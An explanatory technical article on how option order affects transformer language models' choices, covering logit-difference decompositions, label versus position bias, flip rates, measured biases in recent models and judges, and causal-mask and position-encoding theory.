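# How order effects in choices between options arise inside transformer language models, and how to locate them

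## How a transformer chooses between two options

A large language model is a neural network that continues a passage of text, called the prompt, by computing a probability for every possible next piece of text. When the prompt contains a question about which option to choose, the order of the options can change the answer. For example, a user might ask a model whether Microsoft or Nvidia is the better investment and request only a ticker symbol. The model may answer MSFT, but answer NVDA when the user swaps the two names and changes nothing else. Both times, it has chosen the company listed first. These answers are illustrative, but the question follows a template that Dimino, Saxena and colleagues (2025) used to test open models of three sizes in *Tracing Positional Bias in Financial Decision-Making*.

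An order effect is a change in a model's choice, or in the probability of that choice, caused only by listing the same options in a different order. Many papers call it position bias. Primacy favours the option listed first, and recency favours the option listed last. *SCOPE* (2025) reports that on five-option questions, ChatGPT 4o-mini, Gemini 1.5-flash and the Llama models leaned towards the first option, while ChatGPT 3.5-turbo and Claude 3-haiku leaned towards the fourth or the last. The paper compares this to the serial position effect in psychology, people's tendency to prioritise items at the beginning and end of a list, but similar answer patterns are not evidence of a shared cause.

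The direction of an order effect can also change within a single model, depending on the question format. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that gpt-5-mini shifted by 15.8 percentage points towards the first-listed option when it restated its view in open form, and by 23.3 points towards the last-listed option under a yes/no format. Order made little difference to most of the other models in that study. An explanation of an order effect therefore has to be specific to a model and a question format, and it has to start with how the model gets from a prompt to an answer.

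### From prompt to logits

The main design for current language models is the decoder-only transformer (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, 2026). Such a model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. That vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every later component adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that all layers use and that does no processing itself.

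The components are arranged in layers, each with a set of attention heads followed by one MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network). Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, has 32 layers with 32 heads in each.

Attention heads move information between positions. For a given position, a head computes a score for that position and each earlier one, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to combine vectors from those positions. Leaving out normalisation, the output of head $h$ in layer $\ell$ at position $i$ is

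$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell,h}_i=\sum_{j\le i}A^{\ell,h}_{ij}\,W^{\ell,h}_{OV}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell-1}_j$$

where $\mathbf{x}^{\ell-1}_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ on entry to the layer. The weights $A_{ij}$ determine which positions the head draws on, and the matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what it copies from them. The head's weights come from a separate pair of matrices, the query and key matrices, so the two functions can vary independently. Order can enter here, because a causal mask limits each position to the text before it and because most current models encode position in the attention scores. A head whose weights depended on where a company's name stood, and not on which company it was, would contribute to an order effect.

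An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the residual vector by a first matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. In the usual interpretation, described by Zhang and colleagues, the first matrix detects patterns and the second adds stored information associated with them. An MLP at the end of the investment prompt can use only the information from the Microsoft and Nvidia tokens that attention heads have already brought there.

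Because every component adds to the same vector, the final residual stream at the last position $T$ is a plain sum:

$$\mathbf{x}^{L}_T=\mathbf{x}^{0}_T+\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbf{a}^{\ell,h}_T+\mathbf{m}^{\ell}_T\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}^{0}_T$ is the embedding of the last token, $\mathbf{m}^{\ell}_T$ is the output of the MLP in layer $\ell$, $L$ is the number of layers and $H$ is the number of heads per layer. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, derive this sum by applying the update for one layer repeatedly. For Llama 3.1 8B it has 1,057 terms: one embedding, 1,024 heads and 32 MLPs. The terms are not independent, because each component takes the residual stream as its input, so a change in an early head also alters what later heads and MLPs add.

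Two steps turn the final vector into a prediction. A normalisation brings it to a standard scale, and the output matrix $W_U$ (the "unembedding") converts it into one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts logits into probabilities:

$$\mathbf{z}=W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(\mathbf{x}^{L}_T),\qquad p_t=\frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

A model's preference between two options can be measured by the logit difference, which is the score of one answer token, $z_a$, minus the score of the other, $z_b$, before the softmax converts scores to probabilities. The softmax divides by the same denominator for both tokens, so $p_a/p_b=e^{z_a-z_b}$. If the difference is 0, the two answers are equally probable. If it is 1, the first is about 2.7 times as probable as the second, or 73% against 27% when only those two are counted. If swapping the order of the companies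 changes the sign of the difference, it also changes which answer is more probable.

The difference between the two options' logits also cancels out anything that raises both equally. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that one late layer of Olmo 7B Instruct raised the logits of all tokens without affecting the probabilities. Someone tracking only one answer's logit would have mistaken that increase for growing support for the answer.

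Some recent models depart from the plain sum. The models that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) documents widen the residual stream into several parallel streams and mix them between layers. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) treats a different design, in which each attention or MLP sub-layer takes in a learned, weighted mixture of earlier outputs where a standard transformer would add them all equally. Most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to parallel ones, as Peng, Rai and colleagues point out in *Ablate and Rescue* (2026). They write the parallel-stream update as

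$$\mathbf{x}_{\ell+1}=H_{\mathrm{res}}\,\mathbf{x}_\ell+H_{\mathrm{post}}^{\top}\,F_\ell(H_{\mathrm{pre}}\,\mathbf{x}_\ell)$$

where $\mathbf{x}_\ell$ now holds all the streams, $H_{\mathrm{res}}$ mixes them, $H_{\mathrm{pre}}$ merges them into one input for the layer function $F_\ell$, and $H_{\mathrm{post}}$ distributes the result. If one holds the mixing matrices fixed, the final state is still a sum, but each component's output arrives there after passing through every later mixing step. Peng and colleagues trained a 781-million-parameter model of this kind with four streams and found that the streams differed in their influence on the output. One of them kept a strong effect well into the middle layers. To locate an order effect in such a model, one would have to specify the stream as well as the layer and the position.

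### The last token of the prompt

A transformer predicts the first answer token from the logits at the last position of the prompt. Logits at earlier positions predict tokens that the prompt already contains. Because of the causal mask, the last position is also the only one whose heads can attend to the whole prompt. *Anchored Answers* (Li and Gao, 2024) measures there because information for predicting the next token accumulates at the final input token. In a chat model, this token is often a marker that opens the assistant's turn and has no meaning of its own. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the position to examine is the last one before the answer, and the preceding text includes that reasoning.

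### Naming the option or naming its letter

Depending on the prompt, a model can answer by naming an option or by giving its letter. In the investment question, the model names the option by its ticker. A ticker may consist of several tokens, so Dimino and colleagues compare the logits of each ticker's first token. In the lettered format, the prompt lists "A. Microsoft" and "B. Nvidia", and the tokens to compare are "A" and "B".

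Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, argue for having the model answer with a letter. They compared this format with cloze prompting, an older procedure in which the model scores each option separately as a continuation of the question. Under cloze prompting, an option can lose because it is long or unusually phrased, regardless of its merit as an answer. Answering with a letter avoids this problem and needs only one pass through the model. Cloze prompting avoids order effects because the options never appear together, but for the same reason the model cannot compare them directly.

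When options are labelled with letters, the model must also produce the letter that stands for its chosen option. Robinson and colleagues named this ability symbol binding, and models from that period differed greatly in it. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, OpenAI's Codex scored 83.0% when it answered with letters and 65.6% under the best version of cloze prompting. GPT-3, from which OpenAI had fine-tuned Codex, scored 41.4% with letters and 57.4% without them.

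Wiegreffe and colleagues isolated the step with a task that needs no outside knowledge. The prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and offers four lettered colours. Every model they tested could produce the word "yellow" when asked directly, but some could not reliably give the letter. Olmo 7B's accuracy on the lettered version rose abruptly from near chance to near 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, though the same checkpoints could still do poorly on harder datasets.

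In models that have the skill, choosing and binding happen at different places. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, gave four-option science questions to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to recover information from the residual stream, to identify the winning option. In the middle layers, the probes could do this at the line break after the last option, before the model had processed the word "Answer". Wong and colleagues then reassigned the letters at random without moving the option texts. At the line break, the probes still tracked the position of the winning text but no longer its letter. In the late layers, close to the answer, they tracked the letter instead.

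The model may therefore form its choice before the last token and only translate it into a letter at the end. The causal evidence is more mixed. When Wong and colleagues copied the probes' winner signal from one run into another, the answer hardly changed unless they copied it at the final token before the letter. Copying the whole residual vector at the line breaks after the options had a much larger effect. With options matched by content, it recovered at least 70% of the logit that the original answer had lost. Those positions evidently hold something the answer depends on, though it may not be the probes' signal. The study did not measure order effects, so it does not show whether order affects the choice, the binding or both.

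Lettered options also introduce label bias, a preference for an answer symbol such as "A" regardless of which option it stands for or where the prompt lists it. Label bias is easy to confuse with primacy, a preference for the first option listed. Robinson and colleagues gave GPT-3 a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order, and the model's most probable answer was "A", for pizza. When they put French beans first and pizza last, the most probable answer was still "A", which now meant French beans. Either preference would produce this result.

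Li and Gao tested GPT-2 models on five datasets, using only questions whose correct answer was not "A". GPT-2 Large answered "A" on at least 97.6% of the questions in every dataset. Because "A" always came first, the answers alone do not show whether the model favours the letter (label bias) or the first position (position bias). The model's weights give some support to label bias. Li and Gao traced part of the preference to a single vector in a late MLP, and the tokens that this vector most promotes include "A" and "An".

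To separate label bias from order bias, an experimenter has to vary the labels independently of the order. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) presents every pair in both orders, with several wordings and with randomised labels instead of fixed letters. The investment example asks for the option's name and uses no labels, so it can show an order effect but not label bias. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a comparison of models' written answers with the letter probabilities at the first answer token. Where the two disagreed, the written answers were more consistent when the options changed places. An order effect measured from the logits may therefore be larger than the one a user would see.

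### Three ways to locate an order effect

The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to an intermediate residual stream, to show which tokens would score highest at that depth. Because the residual stream is a sum, direct logit attribution can split the final logit difference into the amounts that heads and MLPs add to it directly. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run, such as the prompt with Microsoft first, with the matching activation from another, such as the prompt with Nvidia first, and measures how the output changes. Only patching intervenes in the computation. Wiegreffe and colleagues pair it with the logit lens because an early layer can hold information that determines the answer before that information makes any particular token score higher.

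## Measuring an order effect by swapping the options

The logit lens, direct logit attribution and activation patching all require a measured quantity to explain. For an order effect, that quantity comes from running the same comparison twice, once with each option first, and keeping the rest of the prompt identical. If the closing instruction repeats the options ("answer MSFT or NVDA"), their order there has to be swapped too.

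### The content term and the position term

Call the options $X$ and $Y$. Let $d_1$ be the logit difference of $X$ over $Y$, $z_X-z_Y$, when the prompt lists $X$ first. Let $d_2$ be the same difference, still $X$ over $Y$, when the prompt lists $X$ second. The content term is half their sum and the position term is half their difference:

$$\text{content}=\frac{d_1+d_2}{2},\qquad \text{position}=\frac{d_1-d_2}{2}$$

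So $d_1$ equals content plus position, and $d_2$ equals content minus position. A positive position term means primacy and a negative one means recency.

Suppose $X$ is Microsoft, $Y$ is Nvidia, and a model gives $d_1=1.8$ and $d_2=-0.6$ (invented figures). The content term is 0.6 and the position term is 1.2. Counting only the two tickers, the probability of Microsoft is 0.86 when the prompt lists it first and 0.35 when it lists it second. The choice flips because the position term is larger than the content term. In general, $d_1$ and $d_2$ have opposite signs exactly when the position term is larger in absolute value.

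Someone who ran only the first prompt would report a clear preference for Microsoft, without knowing that two thirds of the 1.8 came from Microsoft's place in the list. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for language models that judge other models' answers, showing that preference and position bias can be separated with two orders but not with one. Its bias parameter $\beta$ is half the position term defined here, so published values of $\beta$ need doubling before they are compared with that term.

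Their proof assumes that each judge has a single bias value. The decomposition above instead gives every pair of options its own two terms, so the position term can vary from pair to pair, even in sign. If it is 1.2 for one pair and −1.2 for another, the average is zero although order matters a good deal in both. The average position term is therefore worth reporting together with its average absolute value. The first measures any consistent lean toward one position, and the second measures how much order matters regardless of direction.

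*Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), which tests Gemma 4 on choices between single words such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", points out that a model's built-in preference for a word appears equally in every arrangement. The preference therefore cancels out of the position term but stays in the content term. Part of the 0.6 in favour of Microsoft could come from the model assigning a higher probability to the string "MSFT" than to "NVDA", regardless of what it has learned about the two companies.

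Measuring in logits also keeps the position term comparable between easy and hard choices. With a content term of 4, the same position term of 1.2 moves the probability of $X$ only from 0.94 to 0.99 and does not flip the choice, even though the push towards the first option is as strong as before.

### Crossing order with labels

When the prompt asks for a letter instead of a ticker, the swap no longer isolates position, because the company listed first is also labelled "A". Half the difference between the two runs is then the position term plus a label term, which is the amount by which the model favours "A" over "B".

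To separate them, the experimenter crosses the order of the companies with the assignment of the letters, which takes four prompts. Two of these list "B" above "A". Suppose that the lettered version of the example gives these logit differences for Microsoft over Nvidia:

| | Microsoft carries "A" | Microsoft carries "B" |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft listed first | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Microsoft listed second | 1.2 | −0.6 |

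The ordinary swap uses only the top-left and bottom-right cells, and it yields the same 1.8 and −0.6 as before. With all four cells, and subscripts for Microsoft's place and letter, the terms are

$$\text{position}=\frac{(d_{1A}+d_{1B})-(d_{2A}+d_{2B})}{4},\qquad \text{label}=\frac{(d_{1A}+d_{2A})-(d_{1B}+d_{2B})}{4}$$

The position term is 0.3 and the label term is 0.9, so most of the apparent primacy was a preference for the letter "A". The content term, the mean of all four cells, is still 0.6.

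Another contrast, the two cells with "A" at the top minus the two with "B" at the top, serves as a check. It is zero here. A nonzero value would mean that printing the letters out of alphabetical order changes the preference between the companies, and that the simple sum of three terms does not describe the model.

The earlier *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) approached the problem less directly, by comparing the effects of shuffling the option letters and removing them. Removing them reduced the bias markedly, while shuffling them changed little, so the paper identified the letters as a main cause. The bias that remained without letters varied by model and task. For the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2, removing the letters slightly increased the bias on two benchmarks, which suggests that label bias and position bias can partly offset each other. *When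 Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) replaced the letters with rare symbols, and the models still favoured some symbols over others.

In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) measured the effects of letters and position on the same questions, from the socioeconomic part of the social-bias benchmark BBQ. They tested "decision models", which return a scored choice instead of text. For Clef-flash, built on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, exchanging the letters while keeping the options in order changed 3.1% of choices, and swapping the options under fixed letters changed 3.2%. The letters could account for almost the whole effect of the swap, although similar rates do not prove that the same questions flipped. For Laya, an encoder rather than a decoder-only model, the figures were 8.7% and 28.8%, so position accounted for most of the effect.

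### Flip rates, noise and accuracy by slot

The flip rate is the share of comparisons in which the model picks a different option when the order changes. It can be measured from the answers alone, so it works for commercial models whose logits are unavailable. But it detects a position term only where that term outweighs the content term. Flips become more common as the options come closer in value, as *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found for financial choices. Flip rates from different sets of questions are therefore not comparable measures of position bias.

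A flip rate also doesn't show which position a model favours, if any. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) ran the decision model Jev on pairwise comparisons from two political science studies and obtained flip rates of 8.8% and 8.5%. In the first study, Jev leaned towards the second-listed statement by about 0.036 on the probability scale. In the second, it barely leaned either way.

*The Assistant's Ideal Self* (Yazan, 2026) reports both quantities for four models, which had to choose between pairs of qualities that a future update might improve. Position bias in this table runs from 0, when an option's place in the list makes no difference, to 1, when the model always picks the option in the same place.

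| Model | Flip rate | Position bias |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 18.8% | 0.07 |
| Gemma4-31B | 19.8% | 0.11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43.8% | 0.36 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 46.2% | 0.45 |

Claude-Sonnet-5's flips went almost entirely towards one slot. GPT-5.6-Terra flipped on nearly a fifth of the pairs, but its flips were split fairly evenly between the two slots. The prompt always put "A" first, so the index cannot distinguish a preference for a slot from a preference for a letter.

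Some flips have nothing to do with order. If a model samples its answers and picks $X$ with probability 0.75 in both orders, two runs will disagree $2\times0.75\times0.25=37.5\%$ of the time, although the order effect is zero. The control is to repeat the identical prompt and count how often the answer changes. For Jev, replaying 493 requests changed the winner in only 1.4% of cases. Mozo Quesada and colleagues re-ran ten of their model configurations with the requests shuffled differently, which changed 0.52% of decisions overall and up to 4.2% for the noisiest model. Swapping the options flipped that model's answers 38% to 73% of the time, depending on the category of question.

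The effect of reordering does not always exceed sampling noise by so much. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, had ten large models rate the sentiment of 200 sentences on a five-point scale, then reversed the list of categories while keeping the numbers 1 to 5 in place. At a sampling temperature of 0.7, the reversal changed 10.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings, and repeating the prompt changed none. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the reversal changed 21.0% and repetition changed 16.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Six of the ten models showed an effect clearly above their sampling noise. With access to the logits, one can avoid this noise by computing $d_1$ and $d_2$ directly, though small numerical differences between runs may remain.

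For questions with a correct answer, many studies measure accuracy by correct slot: they place the correct option first in every question, then second, and so on, and compare the scores. The differences can be very large when a model has little other information. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the answer options of 400 legal questions without the questions. The model scored 12.2% when the correct option was in slot A and 65.0% when it was in slot D, because it chose slot D 45% of the time and slot A only 7.7%.

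The gap in accuracy between slots understates how often order matters. A question can add to the gap only if the model's answer changes, so the gap cannot exceed the flip rate over the same arrangements. It can be much smaller, because gains on some questions offset losses on others, and a switch from one wrong option to another leaves the score unchanged. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found that small models changed 25–30% of their answers when the options were reordered, with about as many answers becoming right as becoming wrong, and attributed this to randomness. But a model with a fixed slot preference would also gain about as many right answers as it lost if the correct answers were spread evenly over the slots. Only repeated runs in the same order could show how much of the change was random.

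High accuracy also hides order effects. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) shows why with a bound. It asks each question once per rotation of its options, so every option appears in every slot. A question that flips must produce at least one wrong answer, so a model with 95% accuracy on four-option questions can flip on at most 20% of them. *Bits or permutations?* cites Tamba's study of four commercial models, in which position bias was statistically detectable only when accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. A benchmark on which a model is nearly always right is therefore a poor choice for detecting its position term.

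Ok and colleagues also examine a common summary score, the standard deviation of how often a model selects each letter. Under balanced rotations, this score is exactly the flip rate multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the answers to the flipping questions are distributed across the letters. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on one benchmark and Llama-3.2-3B on another had nearly the same score, although one flipped often with only a slight preference among letters and the other flipped seldom with a strong preference, so the score alone cannot distinguish these two patterns.

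### Order effects in recent models

Li, Li and colleagues (October 2026) made the broadest recent measurements in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. They used MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects, and moved the correct answer through slots A to D. The table gives the difference in accuracy between each model's best and worst slot, in percentage points. "Direct" means the model answers at once, and "step by step" means it writes out its reasoning first. None of the models had an extended thinking mode switched on.

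| Model | Direct | Direct, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

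Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, but the trend is weak apart from the smallest model, which has the widest gap. When answering directly, Qwen3-235B had a wider gap than Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 had a wider gap than its smaller predecessor. Larger models also tend to be more accurate, which leaves less room for a gap whatever their position terms are.

Worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gap for five models and widened it for three. The gap widened most for Qwen3-1.7B, whose accuracy fell by 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B. Li and colleagues suggest that the examples can introduce their own bias, for instance if some letters are correct more often than others.

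Reasoning step by step helped more consistently. When the prompt included no examples, it narrowed the gap for six of the eight models, left GPT-5.2 unchanged and slightly widened the gap for DeepSeek-V3.2. The benefit did not fully carry over to other languages. With the same step-by-step prompt, Qwen3-32B's gap was 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic, and GPT-5.2's was 3.6 in English and 20.8 in Chinese.

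Li and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy was more even across slots with a thinking mode, in which the model produces a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found the reverse for Qwen3.5-9B on BBQ, where the model flipped on 40–67% of questions with thinking on and 18–27% with it off. The two results are compatible, since one is a gap in accuracy and the other a flip rate, and many BBQ questions are designed to give too little information to favour either group. But together they show that extended reasoning does not always reduce order effects.

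The letters stayed in alphabetical order throughout the MMLU study, so its gaps combine position bias with label bias. Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) used a similar design on exam questions for teachers in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* and acknowledged this limitation. Some of the models they tested avoided option D, which could be because of its letter or its position at the end.

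Pairwise judging doesn't require a correct answer. Zhang, Meng and colleagues showed three judge models pairs of summaries from the SummEval dataset, in both orders and at temperature zero, and allowed them to declare a tie. Their fitted estimates, converted to the position term used here, are about −0.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (compatible with no bias), −1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and −4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. These values imply that, ignoring ties, the models would choose the second of two equally good summaries about 55%, 76% and 99% of the time, respectively.

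The raw verdicts show the same pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 908 pairs when the summaries were swapped. In 794 of those pairs it chose whichever summary came second, and in one it chose whichever came first. The fitted values come from verdicts rather than the models' logits, so they are better for ranking the judges than for measuring anything inside the models. The prompt called the first summary's author "Assistant A" and the second's "Assistant B", so a preference for the label "B" would look the same as a recency effect.

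A small study, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, June 2026), appears to contradict the result for GPT-4o-mini. Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two responses to each of 29 tasks, 50 times per task. GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict was "A" on 21 tasks (72%), which Yagubyan interprets as a preference for the first response. GPT-4.1-mini's majority verdict was "A" on 17 tasks (59%), which is within the range of chance.

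The design makes the 72% hard to interpret. According to the paper, the order was random on every run and "A" denotes the response shown first. If so, a judge that gave the same verdict in all 50 runs, as GPT-4o-mini did on eight tasks, ignored the content of the responses, unless it called every run a tie. If "A" instead denotes a fixed response, the 72% may reflect the quality of that response. Comparing verdicts between the two orders would have settled this. The paper's "flip rate", which averages 13.6%, is the share of repeated runs that depart from the majority verdict, which differs from the quantity defined above.

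Other studies confirm that the direction of the effect depends on the model. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), most judges favoured the first answer. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compared versions of responses containing advertising, most of the eight judges favoured the second version, Llama-4-Maverick favoured the first, and GPT-5.4 showed no clear lean. The tasks differ too much to show a shift over time. But *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) gave several judges the same prompts, with the scores of a five-point rubric in balanced orders, and found that they leaned towards different positions.

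## Why order can affect the choice: causal masking, position encoding and training

The order of options can affect a transformer's computation only through the causal mask and the position encoding, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*. All other operations, including the MLPs, treat an option the same way wherever it appears in the prompt. They also prove that the model's output cannot depend on the order of the options if the mask and position encoding treat the options symmetrically in every head of every layer.

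The mask and the position encoding make an order effect possible, but its size and direction depend on the model's weights, and therefore on its training. A model could encode which company came first and still give the same answer in both orders. Most research on these sources of order effects measures retrieval from long texts or next-word prediction, so it bears only indirectly on choices between options.

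### The causal mask

When the prompt lists Microsoft before Nvidia, attention heads at Nvidia's tokens can use information from Microsoft's tokens, but not the reverse. The vector at "Nvidia" may therefore contain the result of a comparison with Microsoft, while the vector at "Microsoft" is the same as if the prompt had ended there. Swapping the companies reverses these roles. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* reports such position-specific hidden states in long-context tasks and concludes that they contribute to position bias alongside position encodings.

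The mask also favours early tokens in a second way. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses it by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers. Row $i$ of each matrix holds the attention weights of position $i$. Row $i$ of the product gives the total weight of each input token in what position $i$ holds after those layers, including contributions that arrive indirectly through other positions.

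Consider a prompt of three tokens: the first option, the second option and the last token, where the model answers. Suppose that every position spreads its attention equally over all the positions it can see. The matrices for one layer and for two are

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12&0\\ \tfrac13&\tfrac13&\tfrac13\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\ \tfrac34&\tfrac14&0\\ \tfrac{11}{18}&\tfrac{5}{18}&\tfrac{2}{18}\end{pmatrix}$$

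After one layer, the last token draws equally on all three. In the second layer it again takes a third from each position, but the positions now hold mixtures. The first still holds only the first option, the second holds half of each option, and the third holds a third of everything. The first option's total weight is therefore

$$\tfrac13\cdot1+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac{11}{18}$$

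and the second option's is 5/18. The first option now has more than twice the weight of the second, although no position paid it any special attention.

Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In a network of causal attention layers with bounded weights, the first token's share approaches 1 as the number of layers grows. The share of any later token $j$ shrinks at least exponentially with depth $t$:

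$$P^{(t)}(j)\le C\,\bigl(1-(j-1)\,\varepsilon\bigr)^{t}$$

where $C$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants between 0 and 1. The proof relies on the softmax, which never gives a visible position a weight of exactly zero, so every route back to the first token stays open.

This theorem applies only loosely to a choice between two companies. It leaves out residual connections and MLPs. The token that eventually dominates is the first in the whole prompt, usually a start marker or part of an instruction, not the first option. More importantly, the weights describe how much of a token's information arrives, not how the model uses it. Greater influence for Microsoft's tokens could raise or lower the score of MSFT. The calculation therefore explains why order can matter, but it predicts primacy only if greater influence raises an option's score.

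Wu and colleagues ran experiments that come closer to an option swap. They trained small attention-only networks to find which of eight labelled items matched a query, placing the matching item at random so that the training data favoured no position. When they compared accuracy with the matching item in an earlier and a later place, the networks did better with the earlier place, and adding layers widened the gap. Because this retrieval task has a correct answer, the result shows an advantage in finding early items but does not show a preference between equally good ones.

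### Residual connections and position encodings

A residual connection carries each position's vector forward unchanged, which slows the drift towards early tokens. In the toy case, replacing $A$ with $\tfrac12 I+\tfrac12 A$ represents this by letting each position keep half of its previous vector. The table gives the weights at the last token for the first option, the second option and the last token itself, in that order.

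| Layers | Attention only | With residual connections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 17%, 17%, 67% |
| 2 | 61%, 28%, 11% | 32%, 24%, 44% |
| 3 | 79%, 18%, 4% | 45%, 25%, 30% |

With residual connections, the two ends have more weight than the middle, forming a U-shape. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives the same shape for prompts of any length and networks of any depth, assuming uniform attention. Chowdhury then measured how strongly each of 2,048 input tokens affected the final state of an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights, and found the U-shape there. GPT-2 models showed it too. It persisted in the trained Qwen2 model, with added spikes where one document ended and the next began.

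Despite this U-shape, the earlier option still has more weight than the later one. The token that gains weight at the right-hand end is the last token of the prompt, which is part of the closing instruction rather than either option. Under uniform attention, the earlier option keeps its lead at any depth beyond one layer, so residual connections can shrink that lead but not reverse it. A preference for the second option (a recency effect) therefore requires non-uniform attention.

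*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of uniform attention and lets the balance between attention and the residual connection vary by layer. It proves that, under a mild condition on the attention weights, the causal mask shifts weight towards earlier tokens, while stronger residual connections and distance-penalising position encodings shift it towards later ones. It also addresses why real deep models do not collapse onto the first token, a question Wu and colleagues left open. In the version with residual connections, collapse depends on the total attention mixing across layers and does not occur if that total stays finite as depth grows.

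They compared the predicted weights with the measured influence of input tokens in 30 combinations of model and dataset. The average distance between the two profiles was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the theory without residual connections. This is good evidence about how information travels through trained models, but the study did not test how models choose between options.

The strength of the pull towards recent tokens depends on the encoding. One kind, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to distance. Wu and colleagues show that the total weight of a token $x$ positions back, after $t$ layers with penalty $m$ per token, is roughly proportional to

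$$\binom{t+x}{x}e^{-mx}$$

The exponential factor gives more weight to nearby tokens, while the binomial factor counts the indirect routes to each token, which increase with distance. The weight peaks at about $x^*=t/(e^m-1)$. With $m=0.5$, the peak is 15 tokens back at $t=10$ and 46 at $t=30$. Adding layers (larger $t$) therefore moves the peak towards the beginning of the prompt, and a stronger penalty (larger $m$) moves it towards the end.

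Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which Llama-3 and many other models use, rotates queries and keys by an angle proportional to their position, so their match depends on the distance between them. If a model relies only on the slowest-rotating dimensions, attention falls off with distance $x$ as $e^{-c\,x^2\theta^2}$, where $c$ is a constant and $\theta$ is about 1/10,000 per token. The exponents for options 10 and 20 tokens back differ by only about three millionths of $c$. This decay is therefore unlikely to cause recency in a prompt as short as the investment question, unless heads also use faster-rotating dimensions.

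RoPE also does not favor any position before training. Chowdhury found almost the same profile with and without RoPE in the random-weight Qwen2 model (rank correlation 0.99), because random queries and keys point in no particular direction, so rotating them changes nothing on average. In a trained model, RoPE's effect depends on the learned queries and keys.

Wang and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the causal mask and RoPE in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They gave it a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document through the list. They then repeated the test with attention between documents switched off and RoPE left in place. They infer from the difference that the mask generally biases the model toward documents far from the end of the prompt, and that RoPE biases it toward documents near the end. They present this as a hypothesis about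 long contexts. Their evidence on choices comes from judge models, which compared pairs of responses more accurately once the asymmetry was removed.

### Importance at each layer

In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) measured how much each position contributes to predicting the next word at every layer of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B. They slid a ten-word window along eight texts, so that the same words appeared in every position, and scored the vector at each position with layer conductance, a gradient-based estimate of its effect on the prediction. The resulting profiles of contribution by position correlated above 0.99 across texts, including one with its words shuffled, so they reflect the model more than the content.

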